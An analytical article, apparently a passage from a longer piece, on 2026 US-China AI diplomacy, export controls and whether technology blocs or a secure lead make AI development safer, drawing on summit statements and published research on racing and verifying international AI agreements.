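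Xinhua's account includes neither the guardrails nor the military pledge. Xi asked for better communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and said AI must always remain under human control. His remarks are consistent with what Bessent described but much more general. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese ministry's account says Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no safety mechanism.

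Bessent is probably right that the presidents agreed on the principle. In 2023, China asked major countries to be especially careful with military AI, so Xi had little to lose by saying it again. But if Chinese forces later let AI start an operation, American officials would have no published Chinese promise to cite.

### Did Trump reject what Xi proposed?

In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI and would not allow it. Xi was asking for coordination between two countries, which needs no global regulator, so a president could agree to it while rejecting global regulation. News outlets nonetheless presented the two leaders as opposites, as in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

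In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Americans seem willing to discuss dangers with China privately but unwilling to let anyone else set rules for American companies. The main conflict is therefore with China's larger programme, including the UN role it supports and the shared rules and standards Xi called for in July.

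### What did China say about slowing down?

On 15 September, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development, and about how China judged the risks. Guo neither supported nor rejected a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that the speed of development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and keep AI from "getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

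Guo answered carefully. Backing a slowdown would have invited other governments to ask what China would stop doing, while rejecting one would have undercut Xi's talk of human control. A slowdown would also keep American companies ahead, so China has reason to be wary of it even if its officials take the dangers seriously.

Guo pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had released the day before. He said they had updated its classification of risks and made recommendations on technical countermeasures and broader governance. The first version, released in September 2024, already warned that AI might one day escape human control, so the third looks like a revision of existing guidance rather than a change of policy. Guo did not mention any limit on how powerful a model may be. The Framework is guidance for China's own developers and regulators, and he described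 no way for other countries to check whether they follow it.

### Why might closed blocs make AI more dangerous?

People who oppose exclusion on safety grounds usually make three claims. The first is that a country that can't buy what it needs will rush to catch up and so take less care. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If such a system would give its owner decisive power, racing for it makes war and loss of control more likely. They think the United States and China face a trust problem, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other was doing the same.

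The second claim is that exclusion reduces scientific contact, so a laboratory in one country may not learn of a danger already found in another. Some of this contact is risky, because a method for making models safer can also make them more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

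The third claim is about verification. Governments won't accept a limit on training large models unless they can tell whether others obey it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and reports from staff. They warn that much of the technology still needs to be built and tested. Verification would be harder if each side made its own chips, kept the designs secret and distrusted the other's equipment.

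### Why might a lead make AI safer?

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues the opposite in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer that they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. A developer can stop to investigate a strange test result if it is a year ahead of its rival, but not if it is only a week ahead.

The second part of the argument is that a coalition controlling the best chips can offer access to them in return for limits on dangerous uses. The coalition has less to offer if everyone can already buy the chips.

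Both parts depend on assumptions that might be wrong. The lead has to be large and hard to lose, the coalition has to use some of it to develop AI more cautiously, and the excluded country has to want the chips enough to accept limits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) question the first assumption in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because they expect that a state close to dominating others through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, for instance by cyberattack. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the argument, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

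### A simple model of the disagreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) helps to show what the two sides disagree about. It models teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Choosing more safety slows the team down. "Enmity", also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team would mind a rival winning safely. At 0 the team wouldn't mind at all, and at 1 it would consider the rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

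If there are two teams and both know how far ahead the leader is, then:

*leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity*, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader were any more careful than this, the other team would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If export controls double the lead to 0.6 and change nothing else, the leader can be completely safe. But if the controls also raise enmity to 1, safety falls back to 0.6 and the chance of disaster returns to 40 percent.

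People who favour a secure lead are therefore mostly counting on the numerator, while their critics worry about the denominator. Nobody can measure either number for the United States and China. The model also leaves out the important fact that American companies race each other as well as China, so a lead over Moonshot does not help OpenAI slow down if OpenAI is afraid of falling behind Google.

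### What does the record of 2026 suggest?

Cooperation continued this year despite exclusion, contrary to the simplest argument against blocs. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI shortly before the summit. The presidents still agreed to start a dialogue. They agreed on the incident channel little more than two weeks after American officials accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying American models. The talk of guardrails followed the ten-country declaration within days.

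From 1949, the United States and its Cold War allies jointly withheld strategic technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. With the embargo still in force, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972. But each side could count the other's missile silos from space. An agreement on AI training would be harder to check, because a satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what the computers inside are training.

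The evidence on scientific contact is mixed. The dispute over NeurIPS in March damaged that contact, and China's scientific association kept its penalty in place after the conference apologised. However, the dispute began with American sanctions law and was unrelated to Pax Silica. Chinese and Western scientists also met in Shanghai in July 2025, nearly three years after the first chip controls, and jointly called for measures to keep advanced AI under human control.

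The worry about verification looks better founded. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build "their own chip stack", though he thought they were many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further controls to speed up China's self-sufficiency. If they are right, outsiders will know less about who is training what. China's dispute with Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 also suggests that it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept American chips with built-in monitoring, even if China could buy them freely.

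The Trump administration has shown little interest in using America's lead to proceed more cautiously, which weakens the case for a secure lead. Trump cited American leadership as a reason for fewer guardrails. Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which is a reason to keep the lead rather than to slow down.

Some companies have been more willing. Anthropic held back Mythos, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If one forecast is right and Chinese models fall up to nine months behind, American companies could wait 60 to 90 days and still be ahead of China. But they would need a law or an agreement among themselves, because otherwise the first company to wait would mainly help its American competitors.

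There is also no public sign that American officials have offered chips in return for safety commitments. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and he praised Trump's "very firm line" on which chips China could buy. Keeping the subjects apart means that a quarrel over chips needn't end the safety talks, but also that the controls have not yet worked as a bargaining tool. The bills before Congress could make such a bargain harder by taking the decision on the best chips away from the president. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.
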